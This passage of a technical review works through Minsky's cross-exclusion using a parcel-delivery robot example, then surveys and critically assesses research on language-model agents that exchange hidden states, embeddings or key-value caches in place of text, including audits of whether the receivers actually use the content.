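Section 16.4, *Cross-Exclusion*, contrasts this with a marketplace in which the most urgent goal takes control. In such a marketplace, an animal that is slightly hungrier than it is thirsty walks north to find food. After one bite, thirst becomes more urgent, so the animal walks south to the lake, and after one sip it turns north again. With cross-exclusion, hunger keeps control until some strong influence displaces it. This switching back and forth is a problem only if the market reopens after every bite. Smith's contract net avoids it because a robot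 that wins a contract must carry it out. Minsky recognised that holding the market less often would help, but thought it would make the animal worse at handling emergencies.

To apply cross-exclusion to the parcel, let each robot start with an activation level of 10 minus its driving time in minutes. At every step, each robot's level changes by this rule:

```
new level = max(0, own level − 0.2 × total of the other levels)
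```

A robot sets out when its level is above zero and the others no longer inhibit it. The levels develop as follows:

| Step | A (7 minutes) | B (4 minutes) | C (9 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.88 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.77 | 0 |

In the first step, A loses 0.2 × (6 + 1) = 1.4 and B loses 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 0.8. C would fall to −0.8, so the rule sets it to zero. After the third step only B is active, and it leaves with the parcel, although no robot has sent a bid and nobody has compared the driving times.

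As long as two robots are both above zero, the gap between them grows by 20 per cent at each step, so a robot that starts behind can never catch up. B's lead over A, for example, rises from 3 to 3.6 and then to 4.32. But if A and B both need 4 minutes, both start at 6 and the gap stays at zero. They fall together to 4.6, 3.68 and 2.94, and continue to lose a fifth of their level at each step. Neither reaches zero, so each continues to inhibit the other and no robot delivers the parcel. A dispatcher with two equal bids could pick one.

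A little random noise would break the tie, but it might take many steps. If B started at 6.01 and A at 6, with C out of the contest, B would need 18 steps to win and would end with a level of only 0.24. The designer could instead give A priority in a tie, but then the robots would have to follow another shared rule.

The strength of inhibition also has to suit the size of the group. If one robot starts at 6 and six others at 5.9, the leader loses 7.08 in the first step, and all seven fall to zero. Each new robot also needs links to all the others, so a fleet of 100 would require 9,900 one-way links. Section 16.5, *Avalanche Effects*, describes an alternative that would need fewer links. One device estimates the total activity and broadcasts an inhibitory signal in proportion to it.

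A robot that arrives late causes a less obvious problem. Suppose robot D, which needs 5 minutes, joins after the third step, while B is still loading the parcel. D starts at an activation level of 5, but B has already fallen to 4.77, so D wins even though it would take a minute longer than B. This happens because the levels no longer correspond to driving times once the contest has begun, whereas a bid of 4 minutes can still be compared with bids that arrive later.

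Cross-exclusion also needs conventions, because all the robots have to calculate their starting levels in the same way. If A subtracted its driving time from 20, it would start at 13 and win every time. The designer has to fix the scale for the whole fleet, whereas in the contract net the announcement specifies it for each parcel.

### The record of the decision

If the fleet's owner stores every level at every step, the record consists of the twelve numbers in the table. Anyone with these numbers and the rule can rerun the contest and see exactly why B won. Someone who also knows how the starting levels were set can work out the driving times. The contract net's record is less useful for explaining why the winner was chosen, because it omits the dispatcher's procedure for ranking bids.

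The last row alone gives much less information. Robots that started at 0.5, 4.868 and 0 would also end at 0, 4.77 and 0 after a single step, although the winner in that case would need over 5 minutes. Minsky warned that numerical systems generally lose information in a similar way, because a sum doesn't show which components went into it. He also described cross-exclusion as a form of short-term memory that leaves no trace of its previous state when it changes. The owner therefore has to log the levels while the contest is running.

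Even the complete log omits the delivery address, B's request for the door code and the report that the parcel arrived, all of which the contract net recorded. A's bid of 7 minutes was a claim that the owner could later check. A starting level of 3 is a claim only if someone has published the formula behind it, and even then A hasn't promised to do anything.

### "I will take this if you take the next two"

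Robot A might agree to deliver parcel 17, which is far out of its way, if robot B delivers the next two parcels. A can offer this in one message, and B can accept, refuse or offer to deliver only one of the two.

Excitation and inhibition can represent part of this offer. One of the units in Hearn's 2001 thesis becomes active only if both of its inputs are active, because each input contributes 1 and the unit's threshold is 1.5. If its inputs are "B takes 18" and "B takes 19", the unit could excite "A takes 17". A would then take its parcel whenever B was taking the other two.

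However, for the same protection, B will take 18 and 19 only if A takes 17. With both conditions wired in, the robots are stable if both deliver or if neither does. They start with neither delivering, so they stay that way. A conditional promise avoids this because A can make it before either robot acts. In the network, an active "B takes 18" would have to represent a promise at one moment and a delivery at another, and a single activation level doesn't distinguish them.

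The connections also have to exist before the offer is made. If one of three robots might take one of three parcels in return for another robot taking two others, there are 18 possible deals. With ten robots and 20 parcels there are 307,800, and each would need its own unit. B also has no choice, because if A excites "B takes 18" strongly enough, B takes the parcel whether or not the deal suits it.

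The best defence of Minsky is that this test is too demanding for single signals. He never expected agents the size of a subroutine to bargain, and he proposed pronomes and an internal language for structured ideas. Hearn's method suggests how larger parts of a mind could represent the deal. A could load a shared memory with roles such as "my parcel", "your parcels" and "condition", and activate the part of B that evaluates deals. One evaluator could then handle all 307,800 deals, with the roles filled differently for each. The evaluator could excite or inhibit acceptance, so B would still have a choice. Hearn also points out that his units can form logic gates, and that any program could in principle run on them. A pattern across thousands of units, such as the hidden state that one language model can pass to another, could also carry far more information than a single activation level.

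This reply disproves the claim that excitation and inhibition can never express a conditional offer. But to use the shared memory, A and B must agree on which role holds whose parcels and on what "condition" means. That agreement would be the kind of convention Minsky wanted his agents to do without. It may be easy to establish inside one robot, where a designer or a long period of learning can fit the parts together. Two robots from different owners would need to agree on it in advance. They would also need a lasting record that B accepted, since parcels 18 and 19 may arrive hours after A delivers parcel 17.

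## Language models that pass activations instead of text

An excitatory or inhibitory signal is a single number, whereas a language model's hidden state contains thousands. Together, these numbers can represent that robot B is at the depot, needs 4 minutes and doesn't know the door code. Since 2023, researchers have tried passing hidden states between language models instead of text. They don't have to build a connection for each thing an agent might convey, because the models learned during training to represent most of what people write about.

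### Steering and learned channels

Activation steering lies between excitation and these richer transfers. It adds a fixed direction to a model's hidden state:

```
new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction
```

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) describes one way to find a direction by running the model on two prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. For example, an engineer could subtract the hidden state for "there is no hurry" from the one for "this is urgent" and add the difference to the hidden states of the dispatcher's model. Once the engineer has chosen the direction, which determines what becomes stronger, only the strength varies, as in excitation. A robot could use this to signal urgency, but it could not report a driving time of 4 minutes unless somebody had prepared a direction for that as well.

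Two systems from 2016 let agents learn what to send. In CommNet, by Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, each agent receives the average of the other agents' hidden states at every step. In DIAL, by Foerster and colleagues, agents exchange real numbers during training and discrete signals afterwards. The real numbers let the training procedure trace a receiver's mistakes back through the channel and adjust the sender. In both systems, the signals mean nothing to an agent that didn't train with the others. Ramesh and Li note that later researchers found it difficult to get agents to learn a meaningful language from scratch. Language models avoid this problem because their vectors already have content before anyone connects the models.

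### Embeddings: CIPHER

*Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced CIPHER, the method that sends averaged word embeddings, for debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. At each step, the sender also feeds the averaged vector back into its own input, so it never selects a particular word while composing a response. It stops when the embedding nearest to its latest vector is that of the end-of-text token, or when the response reaches a maximum length. After the last round, software replaces each vector with the nearest token to produce a readable answer.

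Pham and colleagues compared CIPHER with text debate on five sets of reasoning questions, using two copies of LLaMA2-70B that debated for three rounds. Accuracy was higher with CIPHER than with text, at 85.0 per cent against 81.1 in arithmetic, 52.4 against 49.2 in formal logic and 66.0 against 64.8 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The GSM8K gain is only two or three of the 200 test questions, which is smaller than the variation between runs of the text debate, but the arithmetic gain is well outside that variation.

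A further experiment used averaged embeddings only where the sender was unsure of the next token, and ordinary tokens elsewhere. This worked about as well as full CIPHER, while the reverse arrangement did much worse. We would expect these results if the benefit comes from the alternative tokens that ordinary text discards.

CIPHER doesn't save computation, because the sender produces as many vectors as it would tokens. The two models must share a vocabulary but can have different embedding tables, since the sender can compute the average with the receiver's table. Pham and colleagues did this with LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B. After three rounds on arithmetic problems, the two models scored 62.5 and 74.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 and 72.0 per cent when they exchanged text.

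### Hidden states: one vector

Ramesh and Li took a vector from further inside the model. Model A has information that model B needs, and the transfer works as follows:

1. A processes its prompt up to layer *k*. Software copies the hidden state of the last token, *a*.
2. B processes its own prompt up to layer *j* and pauses. The hidden state of its last token is *b*.
3. Software replaces *b* with the sum *a* + *b*, the mean (*a* + *b*)/2, or simply *a*.
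4. B continues from layer *j* + 1 and writes its answer as usual.

In one game, A reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and B has to say which country Alice is in. With two copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B, B was right in 2 per cent of cases without communication and in 77 per cent when A wrote it a message. When A's activation *a* replaced B's activation *b*, B was right in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for a single model given both prompts. In a second game, B had to pick an investment using a tip sheet that only A had read. B's accuracy was 95.7 per cent with replacement and 85.7 per cent with a written message.

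Replacement also beat the sum and the mean in both games, even though it discards B's own vector. Ramesh and Li suggest that B loses little because the hidden states of its earlier tokens still contain the question. The sum is about twice as long as a typical hidden state, so B's later layers receive an input unlike those they normally process. Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 in both models after trying every pair of layers from 1 to 30 on the same two games, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

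They then tested the method on seven benchmarks with 100 questions each. This time A (LLaMA-3.2-3B) and B (LLaMA-3.1-8B) received the same question, so A could contribute only its own reading of it. The text baseline was a two-round debate. The figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | B alone | Text debate | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 83.9 | 80.2 | 84.6 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 60 | 75 | 64 |
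| Psychology | 65 | 83 | 85 |
| Formal logic | 42 | 37 | 47 |
| Biology | 50 | 71 | 78 |
| Law | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Public relations | 53 | 63 | 74 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 27 per cent over text, is the relative gain in formal logic, from 37 with a text debate to 47 with activations. B scored 42 by itself, so half of those ten points only make up for the harm that the text debate did. Text was clearly better in school maths, probably because a debate lets both models write out their working and check it.

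Ramesh and Li report that their method needs less than a quarter of the computation that sending text needs. A passes its prompt through 26 layers once and writes nothing, and B has no message to read. However, their formula for text counts a full pass over the prompt for every token A writes, but a model with a key-value cache processes the prompt only once. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the message 100, A processes about 1,100 tokens with text and 1,000 without it. The method then saves much less computation, although A still avoids the delay of writing the message one token at a time.

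### Hidden states: a whole sequence

A single vector may not be enough to convey a long plan. Interlat, presented in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), sends the last-layer hidden state for every token of the sender's message. A small trained network, called the adapter, rescales these vectors, and the receiver gets them in its input between two markers, in place of the message's text.

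The receiver needs training to use the vectors. Du and colleagues rewarded it for answering correctly and for responding differently to messages from the right task and messages from another task. They also kept its predictions close to those it would make from the written plan, so that it couldn't get the second reward by producing odd words. Learning to read vectors from scratch was unstable, so during training they replaced a varying share of the vectors with the embeddings of the plan's words.

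Du and colleagues tested Interlat on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text. With Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver, Interlat completed 70.5 per cent of tasks in familiar settings, compared with 67.1 per cent for a receiver trained on full written plans. Its lead in unfamiliar settings was only half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, written plans scored 38.4 per cent overall and Interlat scored 36.9 per cent, leading only on the hardest level. Du and colleagues also trained a sender to compress its message to as few as eight vectors. This cut communication delay by a factor of up to 24, with performance they describe as competitive.

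According to Du and colleagues, ThoughtComm uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, to infer a smaller set of "thoughts" behind the agents' hidden states. It then gives each agent the relevant thoughts as a prefix to its input, rather than sending the hidden states directly. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) offers a proof that, under the theory's assumptions, this procedure can separate the thoughts that two agents share from all the others. Without such a guarantee, a recovered thought might arbitrarily mix several real ones. If the guarantee holds in practice, designers could see where agents agree before passing anything on.

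### Caches between copies of one model: LatentMAS

A key-value cache contains vectors from every layer and for every token, so it is the largest of the three kinds of transfer. LatentMAS, described by Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, passes caches between agents that all run the same model. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn:

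1. The planner reads the question and its instructions and computes the last token's hidden state in the final layer.
2. Instead of choosing a word, it multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix and uses the result as its next input. It repeats this for up to 80 steps.
3. Software copies the planner's cache for the question, the instructions and all these steps.
4. The critic places the copy in front of its own cache at every layer, and then takes its own steps.
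5. The refiner and the solver do the same, and only the solver writes text.

The matrix in step 2 is necessary because the final layer's vectors are quite different from the embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Zou and colleagues calculate it from the model's input and output tables, so it needs no training. In their tests on three tasks, it raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points.

The baseline used the same four roles but had the agents write to one another. For Qwen3-8B, some of the results were as follows, with accuracy first and the time per run second:

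| Task | One model | Agents using text | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.1%, 449 s | 92.3%, 1,739 s | 93.8%, 543 s |
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 53.0%, 476 s | 75.0%, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 928 s |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 64.8%, 1,064 s | 69.5%, 3,628 s | 74.6%, 1,275 s |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 50.0%, 421 s | 53.3%, 2,808 s | 56.7%, 688 s |

Across nine tasks in this arrangement, LatentMAS was about four times as fast as agents using text and produced 70.8 per cent fewer tokens. On competition problems, the text agents usually wrote more than 20,000 tokens, whereas LatentMAS achieved similar or better accuracy with fewer than 50 latent steps per agent.

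The gain in accuracy is much less impressive. On average, LatentMAS gains 2.8 per cent over agents using text. For Qwen3-8B, this is about 1.3 percentage points across the nine tasks, and the lead in the last row of the table is one problem out of 30. The paper's advertised improvement of up to 14.6 per cent is the average relative gain over a single model, and most of it comes from having four agents. LatentMAS is therefore best seen as a faster way of getting roughly the same answers as agents using text, although a single Qwen3-8B is faster still on eight of the nine tasks.

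Caches are also large. A model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number, needs about 147 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, while the text itself takes up a few kilobytes. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) notes that the transfer grows with every agent in the chain, because each one adds its cache to those it received, and proposes discarding part of the cache at each handover. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also sends only selected parts and reports that this mostly preserves accuracy. Transferring 147 megabytes is manageable on a single machine, but three robots on a radio link would do better to send short messages such as "7", "4" and "9".

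### Caches between different models: Cache-to-Cache

Copying a cache works only if the receiver would have computed much the same numbers itself. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects different models by training a small network, the fuser, for each pair. Both models read the same question. At each layer, the fuser computes a correction from both caches and adds it to the receiver's cache. A trained gate turns the correction on or off for each layer. Training leaves the two models unchanged and adjusts the fuser so that the receiver predicts good responses to 500,000 general examples.

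Fu and colleagues' main receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, which they tested on four sets of multiple-choice questions covering general knowledge, science and Chinese-language exams. In the text baseline, the sender wrote an analysis of the question for the receiver to read. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, a typical general-knowledge question took 1.6 seconds by text, including 1.3 seconds for the sender to write about 80 tokens. Cache-to-Cache replaced the writing with 0.09 seconds of fusion and took 0.45 seconds in total.

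Averaged over the four tests, accuracy was as follows:

| Arrangement | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
| Receiver with extra training, no sender | 41.5 |
| Receiver with the sender's text | 42.6 |
| Cache-to-Cache, receiver paired with a copy of itself | 46.4 |
| Cache-to-Cache, receiver paired with Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0 |

Cache-to-Cache scores more than five points higher than text, but the comparison is uneven because the text baseline had no training. The fourth row is more informative. There, a receiver exchanges caches with a copy of itself, so it gets no information from a different model, yet it still achieves 9.5 of the 11 points gained. Using a different model adds only 1.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the trained fuser and the second pass over the question, not from communication between two different models.

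### What the two models need in common

All these methods require white-box access, because someone has to copy vectors out of the sender and insert them into the receiver. A commercial model available only through an ordinary API returns text rather than activations. Ramesh and Li accept this limit because powerful open models are now available.

The vectors also have to suit the receiver. *KVMARK* (2026), which is mainly about detecting tampering with caches, notes that a cache fits the next agent's attention layers when both agents share an architecture. This means only that the vectors have the right lengths, and the models still need the same weights or a trained mapping. LatentMAS avoids the problem by using one model throughout. With Cache-to-Cache, connecting every pair of ten different models in both directions would take 90 one-way fusers. Fu and colleagues describe the resources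 needed to scale to many models as an open problem.

Finally, the token positions have to match. Two models with different tokenizers may split "Mill Lane" differently, so that the fifth vector in one belongs to "Mill" and the fifth in the other to "Lane". Cache-to-Cache turns each of the receiver's tokens back into text, splits that text with the sender's tokenizer and picks the resulting token that covers the most characters. One model may also have more layers than the other, so Cache-to-Cache pairs the last layers first and works backwards.

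Combining caches from several agents causes a further problem, because the keys in most current models also encode each token's position in the text. If the dispatcher's model received caches from robots A, B and C, each cache would start at position 1, and it would treat three different words as the first. *Agent Primitives* (2026) solves this by renumbering the positions so that the combined cache forms one continuous text. Its experiments use only agents that run the same model, so that the sender's output is a valid input for the receiver.

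### Results between different models

The most uncertain question in this research is whether activations can pass between separately trained models. In the most surprising positive result, Ramesh and Li moved activation vectors between the Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma families without training any mapping. If one model's vectors were longer, they left the extra numbers unchanged. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B as the sender and LLaMA-3.2-3B as the receiver, accuracy on school maths was 75 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the receiver alone and 75 per cent for a text debate. On biographies, however, the receiver gained only 0.1 points. With the same sender and Gemma-2-2B as the receiver, accuracy on biographies fell from 83 to 73 per cent, although text debate did even worse.

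Ramesh and Li suggest that different models may represent the world in similar ways, or that a strange vector doesn't harm the receiver because it affects only one token. The second explanation is easier to believe, since nothing in training would make the 500th number in a Qwen vector mean the same as the 500th in a LLaMA vector. But it explains only why the transfer does no harm, not why it raises school maths scores by 17 points. Comparing the transfer with a text debate and with each model alone doesn't show whether a vector from a different question would have helped as much.

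Trained connections have worked better. Du and colleagues trained a LLaMA-3.1-8B receiver on Interlat messages from Qwen2.5-7B. It completed 71.0 per cent of the familiar ALFWorld tasks, about the same as the 70.7 per cent it completed with messages from its own model family. With Gemma3-1B as the sender, Cache-to-Cache raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on general knowledge from 35.5 to 45.9 per cent, compared with 41.4 per cent for text. The researchers trained that fuser on questions similar to the test, which probably helped, since the pair of Qwen models in the table above scored 42.9 per cent on this test after general training and 46.5 per cent after training on similar questions.

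*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) reports the clearest failure. Zhang and Xin sent hidden states from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, two small models with the same architecture and tokenizer but vectors of different lengths. They used a linear mapping to translate the sender's vectors into the receiver's format. The mapping worked well by the usual measure, cosine similarity, which averaged 0.97 between the translated vectors and the receiver's own, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

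The translated vectors did not improve the receiver's accuracy. On 396 questions that required combining several facts, the receiver alone answered 8.8 per cent correctly. Adding a small amount of the translated vectors brought this to 9.3 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Replacing the receiver's hidden states with the translated ones reduced it to 0.3 per cent. This was partly because the translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but scaling them up raised accuracy only to 0.8 per cent. Inserting the receiver's own hidden states left its accuracy unchanged, so the software for inserting vectors was not at fault.

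A similarity of 0.97 can be misleading because hidden states for different texts often have a large component in common. A mapping can match that component and still miss the small differences that distinguish one question from another. Zhang and Xin conclude that designers should train such a mapping on how well the receiver uses the result, rather than on how closely the vectors match. The successful trained methods, Interlat and Cache-to-Cache, both do this by adjusting their connections according to the receiver's answers.

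The experiment leaves open whether a linear mapping can work. The receiver was wrong nine times out of ten, so it may have been too weak to benefit from any help, and a written message from the sender didn't help it either. The sender was the smaller model and had read the same prompt, so it probably had little to add. In the Acropolis game, by contrast, A knew something that B could not have worked out.

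The experiments also differ in how much of the receiver's state they replaced. Ramesh and Li replaced one vector at one layer and left the rest of B's prompt intact, whereas Zhang and Xin replaced the hidden states for the whole prompt. Fu and colleagues saw similar damage when they replaced the receiver's entire cache with a translated one. Average accuracy fell to 20.7 per cent, worse than guessing among four answers. When they instead added a correction to the receiver's own cache, accuracy was 44.9 per cent, and the gates raised it to 48.0. Adding to what the receiver has computed therefore seems safer than overwriting it when the models are different.

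Researchers have since tried larger and newer models. *Latent Bridge* (2026) connects three large senders, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. It trains the receiver and the connection together, then compares the result with the original receiver. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't separate the sender's contribution from the receiver's gain from training. Cache-to-Cache's experiment with two copies of one model suggests that the gain from training could be large.

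Some newer models are hybrids, in which some layers keep a cache that grows with the text and others summarise all earlier text in a state of fixed size. A transfer between such models has to include both the cache and the fixed-size state. *LatentPort* (2026) translates the complete state of a 4-billion-parameter model for a 9-billion-parameter one, which then continues a document it has never read. The larger model predicted the next 64 tokens better with this state than with one from a different document, and the transfer passed the paper's test for a full handover. However, it missed all three stricter thresholds for coming close to a model that had read the document itself.

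## How much of an activation message the receiver uses

LatentMAS, which passes whole key-value caches between copies of one model, gained only about 1.3 percentage points over text with Qwen3-8B. This is much less than the case for passing activations would suggest, since that case rests largely on a calculation of how much more a vector can hold than a word. In 2026, researchers began to test what the receivers in such systems do with the activations they get.

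### The capacity argument

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 16 bits are enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 65,536. Liu gives the standard version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A token from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log₂ V bits, or about 15 to 17 bits in current models.
2. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits.
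3. The hidden state reflects things that the chosen token leaves out, such as the alternatives and their probabilities.
4. An agent that sends its hidden state therefore conveys thousands of times as much as one that sends a token.

Premises 1 and 3 are correct, but the conclusion compares one vector with one token, and messages usually have many tokens. Liu concedes this. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that a message of 64 tokens can carry about 1,101 bits if the vocabulary has 150,000 entries. At that rate, a text would need about 3,800 tokens to match the storage size of one hidden state. Methods that send a vector for every token can still carry more in theory, but many tasks need very little of that capacity. If robot B's driving time is a whole number of minutes below 60, sending it takes less than six bits, so a single token is more than enough.

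Premise 2 gives the most information an activation message could hold, which can be much more than it actually holds. The sender computes its hidden state from its input by a fixed calculation, so the state cannot contain more information than the input did. A sender that has read 100 tokens has at most about 1,700 bits to pass on, however long its vectors are. If the receiver has the same weights and has read the same 100 tokens, it could compute the vectors itself, so receiving them might save it some computation but would give it no new information.

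LatentMAS comes close to this situation. All its agents run the same model and read the same question, and only the last one samples any words. The cache adds the earlier agents' instructions, which are the same for every question, and the results of their extra computation.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that the receiver uses what it gets. *StateBridge* acknowledges that the effective capacity of a continuous message depends on numerical precision and on how well the receiver can interpret it, neither of which can be inferred from the length of a vector.

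### Signalling without listening

Researchers who train agents to develop their own signals faced this problem earlier. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that a message changes the receiver's behaviour.

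One experiment showed that agents can send informative messages that the receiver barely uses. Two agents played a game in which each chose an action and a table of payoffs determined their rewards. Both could see the table, which changed every round, and they could send each other a symbol before acting. After training, an agent's symbol helped to predict its next action, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. But in 89 to 99.9 per cent of test games, depending on the size of the table, changing the symbol had almost no effect on the other agent. The symbols an agent sent predicted its actions equally well when the researchers replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other agent, both during training and afterwards.

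The signalling was a side effect of the agents' design, in which the same network layers produced an agent's action and its symbol. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the best action, so the symbol varied with the action. When Lowe and colleagues gave the agents separate networks for symbols and actions, the correlation almost disappeared. The receivers had little to gain from using the symbols, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs.

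Deleting the messages is a poor test of whether the receiver uses them. Lowe and colleagues point out that a network can fail on unfamiliar input, such as a row of zeros, even if the messages it normally receives contain nothing useful. A better test is to give the receiver a real message from a different occasion.

### The July 2026 audit of LatentMAS

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied this test to LatentMAS. They kept the receiver, its prompt and its settings fixed and changed only the message, using four settings:

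- no message
- a message that the sender produced for a different question in the same test, of roughly the same length
- a message that the receiver produced for itself, with the same amount of computation
- the message that the sender produced for the question at hand

They define five measures. Positive signalling is whether the message reveals if the sender's answer was correct. Positive listening is how far the receiver's predicted probabilities shift between the right message and no message, and causal influence is how far they shift between the right message and one for another question. The last two measures are how much accuracy the right message adds over one for another question and over the receiver's own. Zhang and Emu report results for all of these except positive signalling.

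The overall effect of communication on accuracy splits exactly into two parts:

```
right message − no message
    =  (other question's message − no message)
     + (right message − other question's message)
```

The first part is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the effect of the right content. The audit covered two sizes of one model and three tests: school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH-500) and school science (ARC-Challenge). For each question, it averaged the results of four messages from other questions. The effects are in percentage points:

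| Test and model | Questions × runs | Overall | Any message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

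The overall effect of −1.00 in the first row is the sum of two larger, opposite effects. A cache for the wrong question lowered the receiver's score by 6.17 points, and the right content raised it by 5.17. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of both effects exclude zero. The receiver was therefore using the content, but the gain only offset most of the harm from the transfer itself.

On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B gained 15 points from the activation message, but more than half of that gain also appeared when the message was about a different problem. Qwen3-8B gained 10 points, of which 8.13 also appeared with a message about a different problem, and the interval for the additional gain from a message about the right problem includes zero.

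Zhang and Emu don't establish why a message about the wrong problem would help. Response length may be the reason. They let the models reason before answering, stopped them after 2,048 tokens and counted a response without a readable answer as wrong. Competition problems often take more tokens than that, so any message that made the receiver reason more briefly could have raised its score. Measuring how often the receiver hit the limit in each setting would test this.

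The audit also shows that how strongly the receiver reacts to a message is different from how much the message helps it. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, some messages considerably changed the receiver's probabilities for its first word without improving its accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where those probabilities barely changed.

### Whether the second agent adds anything

Comparing the sender's message with the receiver's own tests whether the receiver could have produced the helpful content alone. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, although the interval includes zero. The right content raised the score by 5.17 points, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent. On MATH-500, the receiver scored 6.67 points higher with the sender's message than with its own, but this interval also includes zero.

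A second agent has a clear advantage only on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, where the sender's message beat the receiver's own by 10 points (with an interval from 2.5 to 20). The sender's message also beat no message by 10 points, so the receiver's own message gave no gain on average. But a sender's message about a different problem raised the score by 8.13 points. The advantage therefore has little to do with what the sender worked out about the problem, and may come from its instructions or the form of its messages.

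These samples are small. With 40 questions and one run, each question counts for 2.5 points, so the 10-point advantage is a difference of four questions. Zhang and Emu decided in advance to treat effects within one point of zero as negligible, but the intervals for the right content and the second agent are all too wide to show that these effects are negligible. The audit also covers only one method and one model family, so its individual numbers could easily change in a repeat. Its decomposition would still be useful, because it shows that one accuracy figure can hide two effects of opposite sign.

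### When only the sender has the facts

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, August 2026) reports a larger audit of LatentMAS, with 500 questions per test and five runs of each. It compared the right cache with one from a different question in seven settings: GSM8K and ARC-Challenge with three sizes of Qwen3, and a medical exam with one size. The right cache was between 0.44 points worse and 1.52 points better. The largest difference was for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where the July audit had found a much larger benefit. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the difference was exactly zero. The August audit did not test MATH-500, where the July effects were largest.

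Cheng and colleagues conclude that any benefit from the right content is smaller than 2.8 points, which they take to be LatentMAS's claimed gain over text. This limit is generous because the 2.8 per cent that Zou and colleagues report is a relative gain, which is smaller in points. A benefit below the limit could therefore still account for the whole gain. The evidence is stronger on GSM8K, where the interval for Qwen3-8B extends less than one point either way.

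Other controls in this audit show that simply deleting a message can give misleading results. On the medical exam, Qwen3-8B scored 75.2 per cent with the right cache, 74.8 per cent with a cache from another question and 60.5 per cent with a cache full of zeros. The drop with zeros therefore isn't strong evidence that it used the content. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B scored higher with zeros (95.8 per cent) than with the right cache (88.3 per cent). Random numbers of a realistic size brought accuracy close to zero on every test, so the receivers weren't simply ignoring their caches.

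The results were different when the receiver needed information that only the sender had. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender a list of four made-up names, each with a made-up signal word, and asked the receiver which name went with a particular word. Given the cache of that list, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With the cache of a list that didn't contain the word, it got about 24 per cent right, roughly what guessing would give. With a cache from another question, it got only 11 per cent right because it usually chose the option that was correct for the other question, which shows that it was using the cache's content even when that content was misleading. Four other models from three families in all showed the same pattern, although the weakest, Mistral-Nemo-12B, reached only about 85 per cent with the right cache.

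This fits the large gain in Ramesh and Li's Acropolis game, where only the sender knew the answer. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) also reports causal evidence of communication in tests that gave each of two agents a different fact. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) makes a similar distinction for agents that learn their own signals. In some games they can't succeed without communicating, while in richer environments communication is only an aid. Communication is necessary in the parcel task, since only robot B can calculate its own driving time, but it is only an aid in the standard benchmarks, where every agent reads the whole question.

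Even a receiver that needs the sender's facts can't use them if the channel can't carry them. Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on Cache-to-Cache, which uses a trained network to merge the caches of two different models. With its released settings, the receiver answered about 23 per cent of questions correctly when given the right cache, no better than with a mismatched one. Fu and colleagues had trained the network on questions that both models could read, so it may not have had to learn to carry a fact that only one model had. The result also fits their finding that a model paired with a copy of itself achieved most of Cache-to-Cache's gain.

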